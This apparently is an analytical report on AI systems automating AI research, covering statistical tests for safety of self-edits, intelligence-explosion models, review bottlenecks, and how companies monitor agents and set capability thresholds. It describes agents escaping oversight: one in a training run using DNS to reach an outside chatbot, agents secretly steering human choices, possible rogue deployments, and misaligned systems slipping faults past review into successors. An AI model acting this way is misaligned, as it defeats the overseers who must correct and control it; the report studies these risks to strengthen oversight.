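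A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. The correlated case below uses the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured between leading models on a different kind of judging task.

| Test | Harmful edits that pass | Average number out of 1,000 | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One test** | 1% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| **Two tests, correlated errors** | 0.56% | 5.6 | 99.7% |
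| **Two tests, independent errors** | 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| **One much stricter test** | 0.005% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Statistical acceptance rules limit the total risk and divide it among the edits. With a total of 5% and 1,000 edits, each edit gets an allowance of 0.005%. If nobody knows how many edits there will be, the allowance can shrink with each edit. One schedule gives edit number *k* an allowance of 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)), so the first edit gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the thousandth about 0.000005%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many edits there are.

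The rule should also treat an edit as harmful until the evidence shows otherwise. If an edit passes whenever a test finds no significant drop in safety, laboratories have a reason to run small tests, which rarely detect one. Suppose the laboratory requires a new version to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests. A version that refuses exactly 95% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of refusing *n* random requests in a row. To bring that chance below 1%, the test needs 90 refusals without a failure. Much stricter standards need only two to four times as many, with 194 refusals for 0.005% and 328 for the thousandth edit on the shrinking schedule.

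But they can reject good versions. A version that refuses 99.4% of harmful requests, as Shao and colleagues' agent did before it accumulated memories, has only a 31% chance of refusing 194 in a row. A running score avoids this. It starts at 1, and the tester multiplies it by 1.042 after each refusal and by 0.2 after each failure. A version passes if its score reaches 20,000. If it refuses 95% of requests or fewer, the score doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever passing is at most one in 20,000, even if the tester checks the score after every request. The 99.4% version passes after about 320 requests on average, and each failure adds about 39 to the number of refusals it needs.

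The Statistical Gödel Machine, a design from 2025, applies similar methods to self-modification. It accepts a change only when a test shows an improvement at a set level of confidence, and it limits the total risk of error across all changes. This protects against changes that only appear to improve performance. To protect safety as well, the laboratory has to run the same kind of test on a safety measure.

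These rules control for bad luck in the choice of test cases, but not for what the test leaves out. If an edit makes the successor misbehave only on requests that mention a certain date, and no test request mentions it, the edit will pass however strict the threshold. Measuring how often a test misses real harmful edits is much harder. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, showing that it misses no more than 0.005% would take about 60,000 known harmful edits, and the test would have to catch them all. No laboratory is likely to have that many, and edits that people plant for the purpose may be easier to spot than the ones a capable agent would write.

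Making fewer decisions is more realistic. If the laboratory combines its edits into 20 releases, each test can miss up to about 0.25% of harmful releases and still keep the total risk near 5%. Demonstrating that would take about 1,200 harmful examples, which is still a lot but could be feasible. Larger releases make it harder to find the edit responsible for a failure, and each corrected release counts as a new test when it is resubmitted. But larger releases also slow the agent down, which gives people more time to examine each one.

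## Judging whether self-improvement could outpace oversight

Larger releases help reviewers only while the developer is willing to wait. If each new model speeds up work on the next, a fixed review period, such as three weeks, will delay more progress each time, and the developer will have more reason to cut it short. How strong this pressure could become depends on how strongly better AI accelerates AI research. People have argued about that since 1965, but they have only recently had any data.

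### From Good's argument to current models

The mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, so Good went too far in concluding that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

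The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a numerical example of this idea in 1985. In it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nobody expects that to happen. The example leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the need to build chip factories, and physical limits, but most later models have the same structure.

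Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and asked whether using thinking to improve thinking brings growing returns. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treated the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. The models of 2026 are attempts to measure both the effort and the resistance.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from ordinary feedback to full automation. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power (compute). Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

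### The software loop

Better chips take years to design and manufacture, but a better model can go back to work almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software:

1. AI systems add to the labour available for AI research.
2. That labour finds better algorithms, training data and methods.
3. The next models are more capable, or cheaper to run.
4. The same computers now supply more research labour, and the loop repeats.

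The added labour could equal that of millions of researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would provide 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though Chan and colleagues allow for a figure ten times lower or higher. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also doesn't account for whether 20 million researchers could find enough useful work to do at once.

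Two forces decide whether the loop speeds up. One is how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time, written λ. The other is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, written β. Their ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β.

Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. The simplest assumption is that, under full automation, doubling software quality doubles research labour. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates. Progress fades if r is below 1 and continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1.

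In this model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If twice as many researchers make exactly twice as much progress, λ is 1 and the factor becomes

2^(1/r − 1).

In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for the current pace of software progress in training.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling takes | Doublings first take under three weeks |
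|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 135% | 14.8 months | Never |
| **1.2** | 89% | 2.8 months | After about 3 years |
| **1.9** | 72% | 1.2 months | After about 14 months |

These figures assume full automation from the first day, a constant r, and no shortage of compute or data. All three assumptions are doubtful, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

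Chan and colleagues use the longer formula. They average published estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, although researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ord treats λ as at most 1 for this reason. Setting it to 1 and keeping the same r (about 1.39) makes each doubling take 82% as long as the last and delays the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months.

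### How a three-week review compares

At the present pace, software quality improves by about 11% during a three-week review. Chan's averages imply that the eighth doubling in quality would start after about 16 months and take less than three weeks. If the laboratory kept working during a review at that point, it would have a model twice as good by the time the reviewers approved the first one.

The laboratory could instead make every generation wait for its review. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time, and shows why it differs from the doubling time:

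doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement per generation).

If every generation needs a three-week review, the laboratory can complete at most 17 generations a year. But if each generation is four times as good as the last, quality doubles twice per generation, or once every week and a half. Ord proves that a minimum generation time prevents capability from rising to infinity by a fixed date, as it would in Solomonoff's example. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, because the factor by which each generation improves on the last can keep increasing.

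A review requirement limits how often reviewers face a new model, but not how much each one differs from the last. Combining edits into fewer releases makes these differences larger. A laboratory that relies on a fixed review period should also cap how much a model may improve between reviews, or lengthen the review when the improvement is large.

### How good the estimates are

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from work by Ho and Whitfill on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would favour acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

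The estimates could be too high because compute grew rapidly over the period they cover, and some of the gains credited to software may have depended on that growth. They could also be too low because most of them ignore improvements made after initial training, such as better use of tools. They measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the cost of running each one. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour by counting people who published papers in each field, which can err in either direction.

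A more basic problem is that economists have tested these equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year. Applying them to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months is a large extrapolation, and a more precise estimate of r would not make it much more reliable.

### What could slow the loop

**Compute.** Researchers need machines to test their ideas, and a million extra AI researchers would compete for the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. As Chan and colleagues read the limited data, a software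 explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model where capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. In this model, automating research would produce one jump in capability, and further gains would require more chips.

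**Data.** By one estimate, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Models can partly get around this limit in coding, mathematics and much of AI research by making many attempts and checking which ones work. Biology is different because checking an answer often requires testing in a laboratory or on patients.

A large training run can take three months or more. A three-week review adds only 23% to a three-month run. If developers learn to improve the same model repeatedly in one-week rounds, the same review after each round would make it four times as long. As training becomes easier to shorten, the review will increasingly be seen as the bottleneck.

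Some parts of research may take longer to automate than others. According to theoretical work that Chan and colleagues cite, an intelligence explosion could still happen if automation of the other parts, including hardware research, advances fast enough. There is little evidence on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

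The r model starts from full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough at today's level of automation. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the extra research effort from a one-point rise in AI capability
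- the rise in capability, in points, from better algorithms

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. The effect of capability on research productivity then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

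The best available guess is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or 9% a point. Reaching 15% would take a gain of roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since the staff were judging their own productivity. If the true gain was twofold, the result is 4% a point.

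This suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The same paper lists another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year once later stages of training are included. Using that figure and keeping the other inputs the same lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who worked on the paper, call the calibration "very loose". They say an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, but they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

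*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that overseers should not rely on waiting until they see progress accelerate. Its model compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. In the model, a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, as might happen after a company doubles its chips.

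Acceleration could also stay narrow. AI systems may become extremely good at optimising code and training procedures, where tests quickly show what works, and remain mediocre at research that needs new concepts. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration to come first if acceleration comes at all. It might hardly affect the rest of the economy, but the people who oversee AI research would notice it because it would happen in the work they have to review.

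### Researchers who doubt it, and what forecasters expect

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that diminishing returns and other constraints would stop AI systems from rapidly improving beyond human control. Many researchers seem to share some of this doubt while still taking the risk seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Yet 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

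The main division was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and some said colleagues would treat them as cranks for raising the subject. Company researchers said they had seen from inside the companies how earlier objections failed, though some mentioned that strong believers tend to leave universities for these companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. All these explanations are plausible, and the interviews can't show which matters most.

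Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that telling good ideas from bad ones was harder than having ideas.

The sample can't show what the whole field believes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", so people who find the subject silly were probably less likely to take part. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from 2026.

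Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast may be consistent with the lower ones, because a system could build its successor alone but no faster than people do now. Clark sees unpublished evidence, but his company also benefits from high expectations. These forecasts give overseers a reason to prepare within two or three years, but they don't establish when either event will happen.

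### Amdahl's law and the cost of a reviewer

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on work that AI can do 50 times faster and 10 on human review. With AI, the 90 days of work take 1.8 days, so the project takes 11.8 days and runs about 8.5 times as fast. Human review's share of the project time rises from 10% to about 85%.

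| Next change | Days for the project | Speed-up from the original 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 11.8 | 8.5 times |
| **AI becomes twice as fast again** | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| **People review in half the time** | 6.8 | 14.7 times |
| **Nobody reviews** | 1.8 | 56 times |

As long as people take 10 days to review the work, no improvement in AI can make the project more than ten times as fast. This limit slows an intelligence explosion and requires no new technology. It also makes review the most tempting step to cut, because dropping it saves 10 days, while doubling the AI's speed saves less than one. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

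Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. A company in that position has better options than abandoning review. It can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, use AI for routine checks, or reserve people for changes that affect the training of a successor model. The last two reduce human review, so the company should first measure what its human reviewers are catching.

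The example is generous in assuming that the review still takes 10 days when the AI produces much more. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text people would have to read. Ten thousand agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers get through about 100 million words a day, so they could read roughly one part in 10,000 of that output. If computing capacity keeps growing at 3.3 times a year, the share they could read falls to about one part in a million after four years.

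People would not need to read all of those tokens, many of which would be failed attempts that change nothing. But the estimate shows that they would depend on software to choose and summarise what they see, at a ratio of 10,000 to 1 or worse. Lermen points out that a trustworthy summariser is one of the things alignment research is trying to produce.

A similar limit applies inside the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two procedures and AI helps to improve only one. If each uses half of the compute, eliminating one procedure's compute use only halves the total. Gains are also limited for a procedure near its ceiling, since one that is already 50% efficient can at most double its efficiency. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI learns to improve the remaining part. Such a stall would give overseers a chance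 to catch up, though they couldn't count on its timing.

### How control could weaken, with or without an explosion

The danger of having **too little time** depends most on an intelligence explosion. Developers usually learn about a type of failure from one generation of models and fix it in the next, before the models become much stronger. Ord notes that bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. People outside the laboratory would also have less time to prepare. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines.

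AI may also speed up capabilities work more than safety work, which could happen through automation alone, without an intelligence explosion. Lermen argues that code and mathematics have clear scores that an automated researcher can work to improve, while honesty and corrigibility are hard even to define. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers fit this argument, since the agents did well on safety problems that people could already grade. The experiments also weaken it somewhat, because many useful safety problems may turn out to be gradable. The balance between capabilities and safety will depend partly on how much compute companies devote to each.

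Researchers who hand their work to AI lose practice, as Bainbridge's operators did. This can happen however fast AI improves, and slow progress may make it worse by giving skills longer to fade. *When AI builds itself* quotes one Anthropic employee who had not written any code for about five months and another who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two anecdotes don't establish a trend, but these come from the people best placed to notice a fault in a successor model. An intelligence explosion would add a different problem, because even reviewers who stayed in practice would have no time to learn methods the AI had invented that month.

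**Misalignment can pass to successors.** As with the coding agent's saved shortcut, a fault in one generation can reach the next by accident, through training data. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less well understood. A capable misaligned system might also pass on its misalignment deliberately, though unlike the accidental route, this requires the system to have that goal and get its changes past review. Ord warns that a single such system could corrupt every model that follows.

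Inheritance doesn't require an explosion, but faster generations multiply the opportunities. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a fault that reviewers miss and all its successors keep. With one generation a year, the chance of such a fault within a year is 2%. With 17 generations a year, the most that a three-week review allows, it is

1 − 0.98¹⁷ = 29%.

The 2% figure is invented, and real faults won't be independent, and some won't be permanent. A laboratory that keeps an older, well-tested model can sometimes start again from it. But after 17 generations, that means giving up nearly a year of progress, so the laboratory will want strong evidence before restarting.

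People can also give up control through a series of individually reasonable decisions. Anthropic describes the human role as narrowing at each step of AI development. Once Claude's code is as good as a person's, people stop writing code and only review it. Once Claude can run experiments, people choose which ones are worth running. If Claude's choices become as good as theirs, people will hand those over too, for the same reason.

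In the research agent example, a person approves every change to the successor's training in January. By April the agent has a clean record, and the person approves changes in weekly batches. By September an AI reviewer clears most batches, and the person sees only the ones it flags. By December the person has approved every flagged batch for two months, and a manager moves that person to other work. The agent now trains its successor without human oversight, although nobody decided that it should, and progress may have been no faster than in any other year.

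Removing the reviewer step by step is harder to resist than a single proposal to do so, because each step had evidence behind it. It is also hard to reverse. By December the company has planned its work around the faster pace, and the former reviewer knows less about the system than in January. If a competitor has delegated more, restoring any check will look like a competitive disadvantage. The company can at least make the change visible by regularly recording which decisions about the successor a person still makes, how long that person spends on each, and when they last rejected something.

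## Measuring delegated AI research and setting stopping points

A record of which decisions people still make is more useful if outsiders can read it and compare it with other companies' records. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has proposed what such a record should contain. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" for the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents. It divides handoff into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. Deciding includes choosing research directions and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or relaxing the monitoring of agents.

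A company can hand over the review of a successor and the decision to release it at different times. After an AI system has taken over the review, people may still decide whether to release the successor, but they will base that decision on the AI system's account.

### Six levels of automation

The research organisation Epoch AI devised a scale for grading how much of the work AI does in a piece of research. Anthropic now uses it, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its main levels.

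| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| **AL0** | People, with no AI involvement |
| **AL1 and AL2** | Mostly people, with increasing help from AI |
| **AL3, "collaborates"** | AI does large parts under close human direction; people make the decisions and join the parts together |
| **AL4, "leads"** | AI completes most of a task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
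| **AL5** | AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no person involved |

The levels apply to tasks rather than systems, so the same agent could be at AL4 when it speeds up code and at AL3 when it designs an experiment.

### What the companies report

By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from more than 80% in May. Anthropic's fullest disclosure, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. In August more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL3 or above, including the 26% that Claude "led". None of the work it measured was at AL5. OpenAI publishes a different figure, and Pistillo and colleagues report that in November its research organisation used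 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. By that count, agents supplied 85% of the working time (5.7 out of 6.7 days).

Agents therefore do most of the work at both companies, but these figures don't show how much that work contributes. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. An agent workday of failed attempts also counts the same as one that finds a better way to train models. Outsiders will soon learn even less from these measures, because the share of code written by AI is already near its maximum and the number of agent workdays can grow almost without limit.

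An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If Claude leads 26% of the work, it might lead about a quarter of every project, with people closely involved in the rest, or it might lead every task in a quarter of the projects and few tasks elsewhere. The company would report 26% either way, but in the second case some projects would already be nearly closed loops. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every step.

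People have delegated decision-making less than other parts of AI research. At both companies, they still set the broad direction, and senior staff approve large training runs and releases. But at lower levels, an agent that completes a task from a high-level request makes many small choices that a researcher used to make.

### How much people review

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second automated system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority transcripts reach a person.

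People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one to two transcripts in every thousand, which is enough to estimate the total:

- At two flags per thousand, 100,000 flags imply 50 million transcripts a week, and people read one in a million (0.0001%).
- At one flag per thousand, they imply 100 million transcripts a week, and people read one in two million (0.00005%).

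Pistillo and colleagues get the same result, which is easy to misread because it covers only dedicated safety review. The researchers who give agents their tasks also see some of what the agents do, and may notice problems that weren't flagged. Automated systems picked the 50 transcripts as the most worrying, so they aren't a random sample.

The choice of which transcripts people read is therefore crucial. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contain serious sabotage. If the ranking were no better than chance, people would read one of those 100 about every 20 weeks, but if it were excellent, they could read 50 a week. Outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth, because Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the steps in which AI summarises the flagged cases and people review them.

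People could read far more transcripts. Reading 100,000 a week at ten minutes each would take about 420 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive, and reviewers who found almost nothing would soon lose concentration. A random sample of a few thousand a week would need only a dozen or so people and would show how much the ranking misses.

OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions went to human review. That share is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's. However, the two companies may define sessions, flags and reviews differently, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI oversees its agents better.

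### Measures that would show more

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated research and its effects. They are most concerned with what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company's capacity for oversight doesn't determine the gap, because the company may have the staff and tools to oversee its agents but not use them. Six of the measures bear most directly on this gap.

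| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged sabotage** | How often reviewers and monitors catch an AI told to subvert research | It doesn't show whether AI would try this unprompted |
| **Researchers' time** | How many hours people spend on oversight | Hours don't show attention |
| **Defects by level of review** | How many faults remain in AI's work after light or close review | Finding the faults takes a lot of effort |
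| **AI's part in major decisions** | Whether people still decide on research priorities, training runs and releases | Staff may understate how much they rely on AI |
| **Subversion incidents** | How often AI has tried to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | A rise may only mean better detection |
| **Permission lists** | Which actions AI may take without approval | Agents may gain access that isn't on the list |

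Measuring defects comes closest to measuring the gap, but the results can mislead. People tend to review the riskiest work most closely, so closely reviewed work may contain more defects than the rest even if the review is good. A company could avoid this problem by assigning some work to close or light review at random. The measures are also more informative together, since it is more worrying if AI takes part in more major decisions while its work contains more defects than if only one of these changes occurs.

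Pistillo and colleagues build on this list with a stricter version of the sabotage test. The company plants flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, throughout its agents' work and counts how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way by adding images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray displays. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors by planting failures in real agent sessions, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Apollo might gain work if governments required such tests, but the gap it describes is real.

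A company could test decisions the same way, by including deliberately flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject. In a recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agent's influence, but it is a good reason not to treat a person's approval as proof that the person made the decision.

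How quickly staff can stop a run also matters. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Detection worked well, and most of the delay came after a person was involved. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for responding to severe alerts applied, staff missed it by about two hours.

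A surge of flags would lengthen the delay. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept reading 50 transcripts a week, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. They would surely work faster in an emergency, and a company could run a drill to find out how much faster.

### What METR found from outside

Anthropic used AI to help produce its figures on its own agents. Outside evaluators can check such figures and collect evidence that a company might not volunteer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the plausible range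 at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, this would mean that without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The results also show why staff surveys are a poor guide to the pace of research. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. By Amdahl's law, even accurate answers would overstate the gain in overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making research labour about five times as fast would double overall progress. If that is right, the 12-fold figure is probably much too high.

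METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. Its main benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR got a speed-up of 1.9 times by including newer, unreleased models, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Anyone relying on released models would have seen the acceleration later.

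METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's right to redact was a bigger limit on METR's independence. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. A confidential report to a government body would protect the details and still let someone else check them.

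The two sides also dropped a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety. Anthropic estimates that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one week of July, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. It calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. It concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

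### The companies' thresholds

Capability thresholds are meant to turn such measurements into action. The table compares three developers' thresholds for self-improvement. The entries for OpenAI are based on its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and those for Google DeepMind are based on its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Either company may have changed its rules since.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
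|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or helps to double the pace of progress | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. "Critical": AI can fully automate AI research | AI substantially accelerates progress, or can fully automate a research team's work at similar cost |
| **Evidence** | Tests of models, past progress and forecasts | Tests of models; for "Critical", also a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Early-warning tests and the observed pace of progress |
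| **Response** | Broader monitoring, security research, alignment assessments and risk reports | Stronger security at "High" | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| **Must it stop?** | No | Yes, at "Critical", until it has defined adequate safeguards | It must delay deployment until it approves the safety case, but need not halt training |
| **Declared reached?** | Yes, on 10 November 2026 | "High", with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 | None known |

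Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires a halt to development, and its measure of research speed would trigger that halt late. If research ran at five times its old speed for four months before OpenAI declared the threshold reached, the company would already have made as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. OpenAI could stop earlier if it found that it had built a superhuman research agent, but it would have to decide what counted as one.

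Anthropic's trigger comes earlier but has weaker consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company compares its pace with the fastest sustained progress it has made without significant help from AI, and with the pace it would expect now without that help. A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. When the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

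### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the weeks before its planned stock market flotation.

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| **August** | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| **26 October** | Its share prospectus warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| **2 November** | An amended prospectus adds that this has already happened, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
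| **5 November** | METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before |
| **9 November** | Anthropic says that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| **10 November** | A second amendment declares the threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The account of the last amendment comes from Zinner's newsletter, which credits a bot as co-author and quotes the filing directly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms that Anthropic amended its prospectus that day but covers only the finances.

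The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. But they give outsiders little to check. Zinner points out that the filing omits which future models Anthropic has in mind and how much acceleration it expects from them, and that Anthropic had METR redact its forecasts.

METR had already questioned the August figure in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the unpublished figures implied a factor of 1.97. A year at that pace brings 1.97 years of ordinary progress, 11 days short of a doubling. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold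 by then. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR took the newer evidence in November to show that it had.

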